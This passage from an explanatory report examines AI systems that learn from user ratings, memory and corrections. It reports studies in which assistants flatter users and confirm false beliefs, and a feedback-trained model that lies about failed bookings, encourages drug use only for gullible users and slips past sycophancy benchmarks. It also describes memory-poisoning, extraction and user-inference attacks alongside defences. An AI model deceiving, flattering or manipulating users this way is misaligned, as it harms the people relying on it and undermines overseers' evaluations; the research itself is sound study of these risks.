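| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations included mild ones. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate for any topic, and in less than 1 percent of those about software. In the severe cases involving beliefs, Claude typically confirmed a suspicion, such as that colleagues were spying on the user, and the user built on each confirmation. Most of these conversations escalated. In the cases involving actions, people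 sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and some regretted it immediately ("it wasn't me").

The last column of the table is the most troubling for personal learning. People who regretted a message gave low ratings, so a log could in principle record the mistake. But people who had adopted a false belief kept giving favorable ratings, and a system that learned from those ratings would confirm more false beliefs.

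The researchers couldn't observe people's real values or what happened after a conversation, so they mostly measured potential for harm. They used expressions of regret as one sign of distorted actions and value judgments, so the low ratings in those cases are unsurprising. People who click a rating button aren't typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more challenging answer. The higher approval could therefore have other causes, although the pattern was similar across subjects.

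People don't reward agreement in general, either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compares how strongly preferred and rejected responses agreed with the user in three collections of human preferences. In all three, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred response was more agreeable 28.4 percent of the time and less agreeable 19.8 percent, a gap of 8.6 points. Much of this preference was for agreement with correct claims. But when users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap widened to 23.4 points. For such claims in Community Alignment, a collection of judgments by annotators in five countries, the less agreeable response was preferred more often, by 2.3 points. A company's deployment log probably resembles Chatbot Arena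 more, since its users also judge answers to their own questions.

### What training can do with that approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains on approval of this kind. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest version and rated it, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings with a method that needs only thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They used four settings:

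- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful behavior such as drug use or theft, and rated the model highly for giving it.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed, and users who couldn't see the failure disliked hearing about it.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the model more highly.
- In political conversations, users liked agreement.

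Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, report bookings it hadn't made, leave out the risks of smoking and endorse extreme political views.

The researchers then set up the therapy users so that only 2 percent would reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98 percent preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognize the susceptible users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while treating everyone else properly. Their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to recognize, but the result also held without such hints.

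The two main countermeasures had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy chats, even when they made up 75 percent of the data, though it did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using GPT-4o-mini to screen out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking service the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk people out of them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the changes, and when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

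No real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance which users would reward harm. The experiment therefore shows how training on such ratings affects a model but not how many people give them, though the Claude data suggest that some do.

Williams and colleagues trained one shared model, which personalized its behavior using clues in the context. A user profile provides such clues. They expect the problem to be worse with separate weights for each person. That seems right, since an adapter trained on one susceptible user's ratings has no other users' ratings to counterbalance them. The researchers also suggest that people could train a harmful version of an assistant for themselves through its memory, perhaps unintentionally.

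### Whether memory makes models more agreeable

Memory can increase sycophancy without any training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) draws on the conversations of 38 American college students who used a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers gave five models descriptions of 10 personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. The table shows how often the models gave sycophantic answers without context, and the change in percentage points when they received either a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them.

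| Model | No context | Change with the conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalize the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information about the user. The conversations came from real people, but the conflicts were not their own, and GPT-4o did the judging.

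Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect in a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, most of which contained claims that a model should challenge or qualify, and gave them to 14 models. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The matching profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

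Information about the user usually makes a model more agreeable, but long context alone had no consistent effect across the two studies. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, a long, unrelated conversation about math and science lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, but in Jain and colleagues' test, unrelated conversations made Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro more agreeable.

Other tests with artificial conversations also found more sycophancy when models used memory. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports a sycophancy failure rate of 19.3 percent without memory and roughly 37.5 to 44.9 percent with it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found rates up to 40 percent higher with memory systems than when models had the original conversation. They mainly blame the step that extracts notes, which keeps a user's misconception but drops the context that would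 correct it.

Mao and colleagues found that when a model had saved the user's claim, its later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs, compared with 35.6 percent when it hadn't. For the newest models, the figures were 40.8 and 16.8 percent. Models also relied on the claim when answering questions about unrelated subjects, at a rate of 43.4 percent when they had saved it and 17.8 percent when they hadn't. Some of this gap probably exists because models that readily agree with a user also readily save the user's claims. But strongly instructing one model not to save the claim reduced its reliance on it from 35.3 to 29.3 percent, so saving the claim causes some of the harm.

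Taking back a claim in conversation isn't enough to correct such a note. When the scripted user did this in one setup, the agent's reliance on the claim fell only from 36.3 to 33.6 percent. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note reduced reliance to 30.3 percent, and telling it to treat all its notes as unverified reduced reliance to 27.8 percent. About three quarters of the saved claims remained even after two requests to edit the notes.

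### Telling a change of mind from a passing or planted one

A system that never updated its notes would avoid some of these errors but would miss real changes in preference. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of recognizing a real change with an assistant that has recorded a user's preference for detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, a request for short summaries without code appears in its context. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be joking about a long answer. An attacker may also have hidden the request in a document that the assistant retrieved, which is called memory poisoning.

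Existing systems often rely on two clues: how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference, and whether the new claim came from the user, a document or a tool. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit for any rule that uses only these clues:

false acceptances + false rejections ≥ 1 − δ

False acceptances are the share of planted claims that the rule accepts, and false rejections are the share of genuine claims that it rejects. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two clues differ between genuine and planted claims when the attacker imitates genuine ones as closely as possible. The limit holds because, if a rule uses only these clues, its acceptance rate for genuine claims can be at most δ higher than its rate for planted ones.

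If δ is 0.3, the two error rates add up to at least 0.7. A rule that accepts 90 percent of genuine changes must then accept at least 60 percent of planted claims, and a rule that accepts only 10 percent of planted claims must reject at least 60 percent of genuine changes. Changing the threshold can't solve this, because it only trades one error for the other.

In a matched set of simulated cases, the researchers estimated the distance at 0.335 for the attacker they had built, which puts the minimum total of the two error rates at about 0.665. A filter that trusted only the user's own channel accepted 20.8 percent of planted claims and rejected 45.6 percent of genuine changes, for a total of 0.664, almost exactly the minimum. A separate classifier that used the whole interaction history had error rates totaling only 0.33. The history helps because it shows, for example, whether the user has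 made similar changes before.

CAPTURE, the researchers' system, uses the history to choose among six actions. It can keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, put the claim in quarantine or ask the user. Its memories also fade at different rates. Leaving aside a learned adjustment, confidence in a memory falls in proportion to e^(−γt), where t is the number of days since the user last confirmed it and γ depends on the kind of memory:

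| Kind of memory | Example | γ | Confidence left after nine days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Wants a formal tone at work | 0.01 | 91% |
| Contextual | Short emails to suppliers | 0.1 | 41% |
| Transient | Two lines before boarding | 0.5 | 1% |

Replacing a stable memory takes two clear statements in separate sessions, or three in one session. Because confidence fades over time, a contextual preference that comes up once a quarter would lose nearly all its confidence between uses. But the system might still retrieve the preference, since confidence makes up only a fifth of the retrieval score.

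A claim in quarantine can't influence any response. If nothing confirms it within 14 days, the system discards it. The delay protects against planted claims but also makes the system slower to adapt to some real changes.

Asking the user avoids the limit because it adds information. If δ is 0.3 and genuine and planted claims are equally common, the best rule using the two clues is wrong 35 percent of the time. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong answer, plus the burden of interrupting the user as a fraction of the harm from a mistake, is less than 0.35. CAPTURE asks when it is unsure which action to take, at most about once in 12 interactions.

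The researchers tested CAPTURE on 480 simulated conversations kept out of its training. Another learned system, a transformer, had the same training labels but a simpler memory.

| Method | Genuine changes followed | Planted claims that worked | Jokes, typos and weak hints stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| Trust only the user's channel | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
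| Transformer with the same labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE offers the best compromise here, but the transformer comes close, so most of CAPTURE's advantage over simple rules comes from training on labeled examples. CAPTURE is also less secure against an attacker who adapts. When the attacker had its weights and searched for the most effective wording, the share of planted claims that worked rose from 11.5 to 24.7 percent. The channel filter let through 22.1 percent under a similar attack, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter is weakest against text that a user pastes from a document, because that text arrives through the trusted channel. When the attacker didn't adapt, 43.6 percent of attacks using pasted text worked against the filter and 17.5 percent worked against CAPTURE.

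The researchers also collected two to three weeks of conversations from 40 people and replayed them with planted claims. Participants rated CAPTURE's responses 4.1 on average, compared with 3.8 for a memory that simply replaced old preferences with new ones. CAPTURE's questions always got the right answer in this replay because the answers came from the participants' stored labels. Real users would sometimes ignore or misread the questions.

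CAPTURE is designed to test whether a user really holds a preference, which addresses passing or local wishes. But a user's sincere belief in Sentimental Archiving would pass every check. A separate safety filter, which no memory can loosen, is meant to block dangerous responses, but bad decluttering advice isn't dangerous in that sense.

### Which preferences a system should learn

Even after a system has correctly identified a genuine preference, its developer has to decide whether to serve it. One view is that the user should decide, which is most convincing for matters of taste, where the alternative is to give everyone what the majority likes. For example, few of the WildChat users sampled for RLHI preferred a casual tone, and a model trained for the average user would rarely suit those few. Sharma and colleagues argue similarly that people have to discover their own values, and that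 an AI that substitutes its judgment for the user's risks disempowering them, even if it is meant to help. They also do not consider deference harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to follow someone else's guidance.

The best reply is that respecting a preference assumes it is the person's own. The Claude users who became convinced they were under surveillance were sincere, but Claude's confirmations had helped convince them. If Claude learned their preference for confirmation, it would be respecting a wish it had helped create. A defender of autonomy can accept this and still object to overruling people, arguing that the assistant should give them accurate information and real alternatives, then accept what they choose.

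Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, argue that society should limit personalization. They want users to benefit from it and agree that people can legitimately disagree about language, conversational norms and values, but their three-tiered framework lets users adapt a model only within bounds set by organizations and by national or supranational authorities. The strongest reason for such limits is that personalization affects people who have no say in it, such as someone who receives a threatening message that an assistant has learned to write. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds the risk that, even if each user welcomes their own profile, many such profiles could together create echo chambers and divide public debate.

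Critics can object that whoever sets the limits may treat an unpopular taste as a danger, so the minorities that personalization should help could lose the most. General limits are also poorly suited to much of the harm described here. No plausible law would forbid an assistant to agree that someone's partner is behaving badly, because the same sentence can help one person leave an abusive relationship and push another to end a good one.

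Another approach is to learn what people would want after thinking it over, instead of what they click in the moment. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on short-term preferences may not serve users' long-term interests, and the people who regretted sending Claude's messages are an example of how the two can differ. A developer could ask for ratings again weeks later, or have users approve important notes before the system saves them, which would suit people who, like the PRISM-X participants, would rather be asked.

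But what users would want on reflection is hard to observe. Most of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs expressed no regret, so a later rating might only repeat the first. Without evidence of what a user would want, the developer or the model has to guess, and can use that guess to justify almost anything. When Williams and colleagues had their manipulative model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user.

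## Privacy of correction logs

To learn from a user's corrections, a company has to collect them and keep them for at least a while. Employees or contractors may then read them. A shared model trained on them may reveal them to strangers, and an assistant with a memory may bring up details from one conversation in another where they don't belong. These risks need separate protections, because staff may still be able to read a conversation when training is turned off, and deleting a chat doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

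### What a correction reveals

Corrections often contain facts the company didn't have, such as the manager's warehouse hours. The facts clinicians add to AI-drafted notes are about patients, who don't use the software.

A correction can also confirm a fact about the user. A question about blood thinners could be about anyone, but "No, I can't take ibuprofen, I'm on warfarin" reveals the user's own medication. Changing "your husband" to "your wife" reveals the gender of the user's spouse. The model learns from the corrected text, so a developer can't remove every such fact without losing some of the training signal.

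Repeated edits can reveal more about a user than any single edit. A year of edits records the user's spelling, favorite phrases, working hours and sign-off. A system might use this record to guess the user's native language, or their religion if they keep moving meetings away from Friday afternoons. Such guesses can be wrong, and the user may never learn that the system made them.

A programmer's correction log can include an employer's code. GitHub may collect data from Copilot users, including the suggestions they accept or modify, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and the project's structure. It doesn't train on private repositories in storage, but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while someone is working. It excludes repositories owned by enterprise customers, so the risk falls mainly on employers who have no enterprise account and whose staff use personal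 accounts.

### Who can read it

Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, read a subset of Gemini conversations. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, they judge whether responses were poor and suggest better ones. Google asks users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Authorized OpenAI staff may access conversations for purposes such as support and legal matters, and to improve the company's models unless the user has opted out.

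Google disconnects conversations from users' accounts before sending them to contractors. This hides the account name, but the manager's emails still contain names, prices and a signature. Disconnecting them also makes deletion harder. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, because, it says, those chats are no longer connected to the account.

### What the companies' terms allow

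Before 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer conversations only if users explicitly allowed it. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to choose whether to allow training if they wanted to keep using Claude after October 8, 2025. Anthropic presents this as giving users control. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because training now happens unless users disable the setting. People who click through a pop-up without reading it may not know what they chose.

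OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* describe similar settings. Martisiute's *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* (2026) explains that Cursor's individual users decide at sign-up whether to allow training on their data, and Martisiute herself allowed it by accident.

| Company | Training on personal accounts | How to stop it | How long the company keeps the data | Business accounts |
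|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | If the user's setting allows it | Change the privacy setting | 5 years with training allowed, otherwise 30 days | No training by default |
| OpenAI | On by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Saved chats stay in the history; temporary chats up to 30 days | No training by default |
| Google | While "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity" | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; reviewed chats up to 3 years | Work accounts may have different terms |
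| GitHub | On by default since April 24, 2026 | Opt out in the privacy settings | No period stated in the announcement | Copilot Business and Enterprise excluded |
| Cursor | When Privacy Mode is off | Turn on Privacy Mode | No fixed period | Privacy Mode on by default for teams |

Rating a response can bypass these settings. If the manager opts out of training at OpenAI and then clicks thumbs-down on a chatty email, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including the order confirmation pasted into it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, separated from the user's ID, and may train on it. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when someone on a business account rates a response, so one employee's click can give Anthropic material that the company's contract would otherwise keep out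 of training.

When a user with "Keep activity" off submits feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploads. Cursor's *Privacy Policy* allows it to store the whole exchange that a user gives feedback on and use it for training. GitHub lists ratings among the data it collects but doesn't specify in its announcement whether it collects anything more when someone who has opted out submits a rating.

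Cursor's terms cover "editor actions" and GitHub's cover modified suggestions, so a programmer whose account allows training supplies corrections by fixing code, without a separate click.

A company's ownership can also change while its privacy terms stay the same. Cursor may share personal data with its affiliates, including any company that controls it. Since August 2026, that company has been SpaceX. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a potential problem that Cursor engineers discovered in the weeks before the launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent. An investigation doesn't prove that anyone misused data. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, Grok Bot has its own data flows, separate from the editor where Privacy Mode applies. Companies can also release features before publishing terms for them. Constantin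 (2026), in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, reported that Cursor had turned on a code-hosting service for paid plans without publishing data terms for it.

### Getting training text back out of a model

Language models sometimes memorize training text and repeat it, and an extraction attack tries to make them do so. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Yue and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Yelp reviews and tested it with planted strings. Without privacy protection, the model reproduced those strings 80 percent of the time.

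*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a test closer to the manager's situation. It used the Enron emails, a public collection of real messages from employees of a failed energy company. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for two small models on emails containing phone numbers and varied how often each email appeared in the training data. They gave each model the text before a number and had it continue with the most likely tokens. The attack succeeded only if every digit was right.

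*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that extraction of sensitive information increases sharply as the information appears more often in the fine-tuning data. The number of repetitions at which this happens varies substantially between models and even between training runs, so developers can't rely on a single safe limit. Correction logs are likely to repeat sensitive information. If the assistant keeps leaving out the manager's direct phone number and the manager keeps adding it, the phone number appears in every edited email.

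The evidence on adapters is mixed. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models fine-tuned with LoRA were highly resistant to extraction, even under a loose definition of memorization. But this result is more reassuring about strangers looking for secrets than about a supplier who has old emails from the manager. The standard attack that the paper builds on starts from an almost empty prompt and lets the model write freely, as a stranger would. The Enron attack starts with the beginning of the right email, as the supplier could.

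In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a document tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) collects fifteen such attacks on LoRA models. Several compare the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, because the differences between them come from the fine-tuning data. A company that trains adapters for an open model can't prevent this comparison by withholding the original model, since anyone can download it.

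According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), chat models rarely repeat memorized training data in response to standard extraction attacks, but further fine-tuning can make them do so. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Customers might be able to recover users' corrections from a shared model by fine-tuning it. The risk is probably lower for a correction that appears once than for a news article copied across the web.

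### Recognizing a person from other things they wrote

A supplier doesn't need any of the manager's training emails to find out whether the manager's data helped train a model. Other emails from the manager may be enough, as Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, showed with an attack that uses only fresh samples of a person's writing. For each of m samples, the attacker compares the probability of the text under the fine-tuned model, π(x), with its probability under a reference model that hasn't trained on this person's data, π₀(x). The public model from before fine-tuning will do. The score is the average logarithm of the ratio:

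score = (1/m) Σ log( π(xᵢ) / π₀(xᵢ) )

If the fine-tuned model makes three emails e², e³ and e⁴ times as likely as the reference model does, the score is (2 + 3 + 4)/3, or 3. A high score suggests that the model has learned this person's vocabulary, subjects or signature. Dividing by the reference probability is necessary because any model gives bland text a high probability.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, on real text from some users and held out other users for comparison. They measured the attack's success as the chance that a random user whose text was used in training scores higher than a random user whose text was not, so guessing would give 50 percent. The result was 88 percent for 136 Enron employees, 66 percent for news articles grouped by website, and 56 percent for 5,194 Reddit users. With only one email per person, the attack reached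 73.2 percent on Enron. It worked equally well on a model ten times larger.

People were easier to recognize if they supplied a large share of the data or wrote differently from everyone else. Both apply to someone who constantly corrects an assistant. Kandpal and colleagues also created artificial users by inserting the same short phrase into all of a real user's texts. A ten-token phrase raised success in recognizing users on Reddit from 56 to 65 percent, so an email signature alone could make a person noticeably easier to recognize.

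The attack is less useful for naming individuals than these percentages make it look. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5 percent of outsiders, it identified 27.9 percent of the Enron participants. If 100 people out of 10,000 had contributed data, the same rates would give about 28 correct identifications and 495 false ones. The attacker also needs the model's probabilities for chosen text, which a normal chat window doesn't show. Learning that the manager's data helped train a general assistant reveals little beyond the fact that the manager used it. Participation is more sensitive when the model is specialized, such as one trained only on data from patients with a rare disease.

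| Protection | Data | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 texts per person instead of 100 | News, artificial users | 77% | Close to 50% |
| Removing a user's duplicate texts | News | 65.7% | 59.1% |
| Limiting the size of each training update | News, artificial users | No effect | No effect |
| Adding calibrated noise to protect each text | Enron | 88.1% | 64.7–67.9% |

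Limiting each person's contribution worked best, and it would also make it harder for one account to poison a shared model. But it requires many users and discards most of what the model could learn from people who correct it often. Stopping training early helped little. On the news data, the attack reached 95 percent of its final success after 5 percent of the training.

### A guarantee for the whole person

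Defeating one attack doesn't rule out a better one. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack could learn from the trained model. Suppose D and D′ are two training logs that are identical except that one contains all of the manager's data and the other contains none. A training procedure M has user-level differential privacy if, for every set S of models it might produce, and with D and D′ in either order,

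P[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · P[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

A small ε means that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the manager's data. δ allows for a small chance that this guarantee fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

Many language-model experiments use a weaker version in which the two logs differ by only one text. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, point out that this protects users unequally when some contribute more than others. Suppose a developer protects each correction with an ε of 0.1, and the manager makes 50 corrections. Removing one correction changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. Removing all 50 can change it by that factor 50 times over, which is e^5, or about 148. The manager's corrections as a whole are therefore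 protected only with an ε of 5.

If we ignore δ, an attacker who thought there was a 1 percent chance that the log contained one particular correction could raise that estimate to at most 1.1 percent. For the manager's whole set of 50, the attacker could raise the same 1 percent estimate to at most 60 percent. The allowance δ grows even faster. If it is one in a million for each correction, it is about one in 700 for all 50.

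Chua and colleagues compare two ways to protect all of a person's corrections together. The first divides each person's ε among their corrections. If nobody may contribute more than 50 corrections and each person should get an ε of 1, each correction needs an ε of 0.02. The second limits each person's effect on training directly. At every step, the developer computes one update for each selected user, shrinks any that are too large, adds them together, and adds enough random noise to hide any single user's update. Shrinking updates without adding noise doesn't protect anyone, as the table above suggests.

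Repeated training weakens the privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that privacy losses accumulate when several analyses use the same data. If a company updated its model weekly on a log that included the manager, and each update had an ε of 0.1, adding these values would give a total ε of 5.2 after a year. More careful accounting can produce a lower total, but a product that retrains every few hours still needs a limit on how often it uses one person's data.

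The noise also makes models worse. In Kandpal and colleagues' Enron test, protecting each email raised the model's prediction error from 2.43 to between 2.67 and 2.77. Ordinary training got below 2.67 after a third of one pass through the data. Private training took 24 hours, compared with an hour and a half for ordinary training. Yue and colleagues found that private training did almost no harm when they used their model to generate reviews for training a classifier. That task can tolerate noise because a generated review only has to resemble reviews in general.

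Formal guarantees can also be much weaker than the protection people actually get. At an ε of 32, the formula allows a ratio of about 79 trillion, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee, yet the attack's success on Enron still fell from 88.1 to 67.9 percent. However, at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of outsiders, the attack identified slightly more participants with the noise than without it. The dataset was small enough that the difference could be only a few people. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) likewise treats the practical protection as an open question, especially when developers train adapters instead of the whole model.

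### Why personal learning needs a different guarantee

User-level differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one person's data. This suits pooled training, but it would prevent a personal assistant from learning from its user's repeated corrections. Suppose an assistant would write a short, formal supplier email 5 percent of the time without a manager's corrections. With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, it could do so at most 13.6 percent of the time, however many corrections the manager made.

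The simplest solution is isolation, where the manager's notes or adapter affect only the manager's own requests. This keeps the manager's corrections private from other users, but it also prevents the manager's assistant from learning from other users' corrections.

Joint differential privacy allows some sharing. It applies the same formula to what everyone except the manager receives:

P[ M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · P[ M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S ] + δ

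M(D)₋ᵢ denotes the results given to all users except user i, and the two logs differ only in user i's data. The manager's own results can change as much as necessary. A company can meet this condition by training the shared model with user-level differential privacy and then adding each person's notes or adapter separately. The manager's data can then affect another user's assistant only through the shared model, and further processing that doesn't use that data can't weaken the guarantee. The company has to protect every shared component in this way, including a common starting point for personal adapters.

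Joint privacy assumes that only the manager sees the manager's results, but when an email goes to the supplier, the supplier sees whatever the assistant put in it.

### Training on phones instead of servers

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns to predict the next word from what people type, which includes private messages. It uses federated learning, which keeps the text on the phone:

1. Google's server sends the current model to a group of phones.
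2. Each phone trains the model on its owner's typing.
3. The phone sends back the change in the model's weights, without the text.
4. The server limits the size of each phone's change, combines the changes and adds noise.
5. The next group of phones receives the updated model.

Without the noise, the combined weights could still reveal something about a person's typing. In 2024, Google reported values of ε between 0.994 and 13.69 for its Gboard models, with a δ of one in ten billion. At the lowest ε, one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 2.7. At the highest, the limit is about 880,000, so "trained with differential privacy" can describe very different levels of protection. Noise makes predictions less accurate, but averaging over twice as many phones halves its effect, so a keyboard with many users loses less accuracy.

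Gboard's models are small enough to train on a phone, but Kandpal and colleagues noted in 2023 that methods for user-level privacy in federated learning were designed for small models and didn't yet scale to large language models. A more basic problem with cloud assistants is that the company already receives the manager's request and writes the draft on its own servers, so keeping the edit on the manager's computer would hide only the last step.

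### A memory in the wrong conversation

Suppose the manager corrects an email about a payment by writing, "We can't pay before March, cash is tight." The assistant saves the correction. Two weeks later, it drafts a message to a supplier who is negotiating the price and mentions the cash problem to explain a delay. When the email goes out, the supplier learns about the problem, even though no outsider attacked the system and the manager's data had stayed in the manager's account until then.

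This kind of leak is plausible because, as noted earlier, models often use personal information where it doesn't fit. But the studies that found this tested preferences and answer quality, not whether models disclose secrets to outsiders.

Agents increase the privacy risk because they can send information before the user has read it. Google warns that Gemini may unexpectedly share data with third parties. The information it shares during a task can include material from connected apps that the user considers sensitive. Gemini's memory may also draw on sensitive information from past chats.

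Temporary chats partly protect privacy. Neither Google nor OpenAI uses them for training, and at OpenAI they don't create new memories. But a ChatGPT user can choose a personalized temporary chat, which still draws on existing memories. Storing memories separately for different purposes would protect users more, since the system couldn't retrieve notes about a company's finances when drafting a message to a supplier. The system could also show the user which stored facts appear in a message before it is sent.

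### Deleting what a system has learned

Erasing a written memory is the easiest kind of deletion, provided the system also finds copies it has merged into other notes. The user may also need to delete the original conversation. Google, for example, tells users to delete a past chat if they don't want Gemini to use it to personalize responses. Changes to data in a connected app may take days to affect Gemini. Deleting an adapter removes everything stored in it, including lessons the user wanted to keep.

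Removing the manager's influence from a shared model is much harder. Anthropic says it won't use deleted conversations for future training, and OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations. Neither policy changes a model already trained on the data. The certain way to remove the influence is to retrain from a version that wasn't trained on the manager's corrections. A developer can reduce the computation this takes by dividing users into groups, training a separate component on each group's data, and retraining only the component for the manager's group.

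Approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, instead adjust the existing weights, for example to make the model less likely to generate the manager's text. It is hard to show that these methods worked. Kandpal and colleagues suggest using their attack to audit models before release, and a developer could run the same test after unlearning. If the attack could still detect that the model was trained on the manager's text, some influence would remain. A failed attack would not prove that the influence was gone, because a different attack might succeed.

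Even exact removal is uncertain when a deployed model keeps training on users' reactions to its responses. A model updated every five hours goes through about 144 versions in 30 days. If the manager's corrections affected the first version, they slightly influenced the responses that later users saw, and those users' reactions trained subsequent versions. The company can delete the manager's records and retrain, but it can't find out how those users would have reacted to a model trained without those records. User-level differential privacy would avoid much of this problem by keeping any one person's influence on the model very small.

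### European law and trained models

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature and on its "legitimate interests" for training and improving models. Users can withdraw consent at any time. They can also object to processing based on legitimate interests, which the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. People can also ask the company to give them access to their data, correct it and, in many circumstances, erase it. People who are only mentioned in a correction, such as the supplier's sales representative, also have these rights but may not know that the log exists.

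Whether the right to erasure applies to a trained model depends on whether its weights contain personal data, and regulators have given different answers. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious in an opinion that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining the data through queries, is insignificant. It also said that authorities should judge this case by case, and that they can consider resistance to extraction and membership inference attacks as part of the evidence.

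The board also said that training a model unlawfully can affect whether a company may lawfully deploy it. Authorities can fine the company, order it to erase part of a dataset or, in serious cases, order it to delete the model. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission had already required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

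## Whether personal tuning weakens shared safety behavior

Even if a company handles the purchasing manager's corrections lawfully and keeps them private, learning from them could change how the assistant responds to requests unrelated to email. Developers intend some safety behavior to hold for every user, such as refusing to write a threat or checking before an irreversible payment. Personal learning can weaken this shared behavior in three ways. Training on harmless corrections can weaken refusals as a side effect, stored memories can make a harmful request look innocent, and complaints about refusals can teach a model to refuse less.

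There is strong evidence that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but the experiments used generic data instead of one person's corrections. The evidence on memory is also fairly strong, though those experiments used invented users. The evidence on complaints about refusals is weaker, even though such complaints are the most direct threat to shared safety behavior.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

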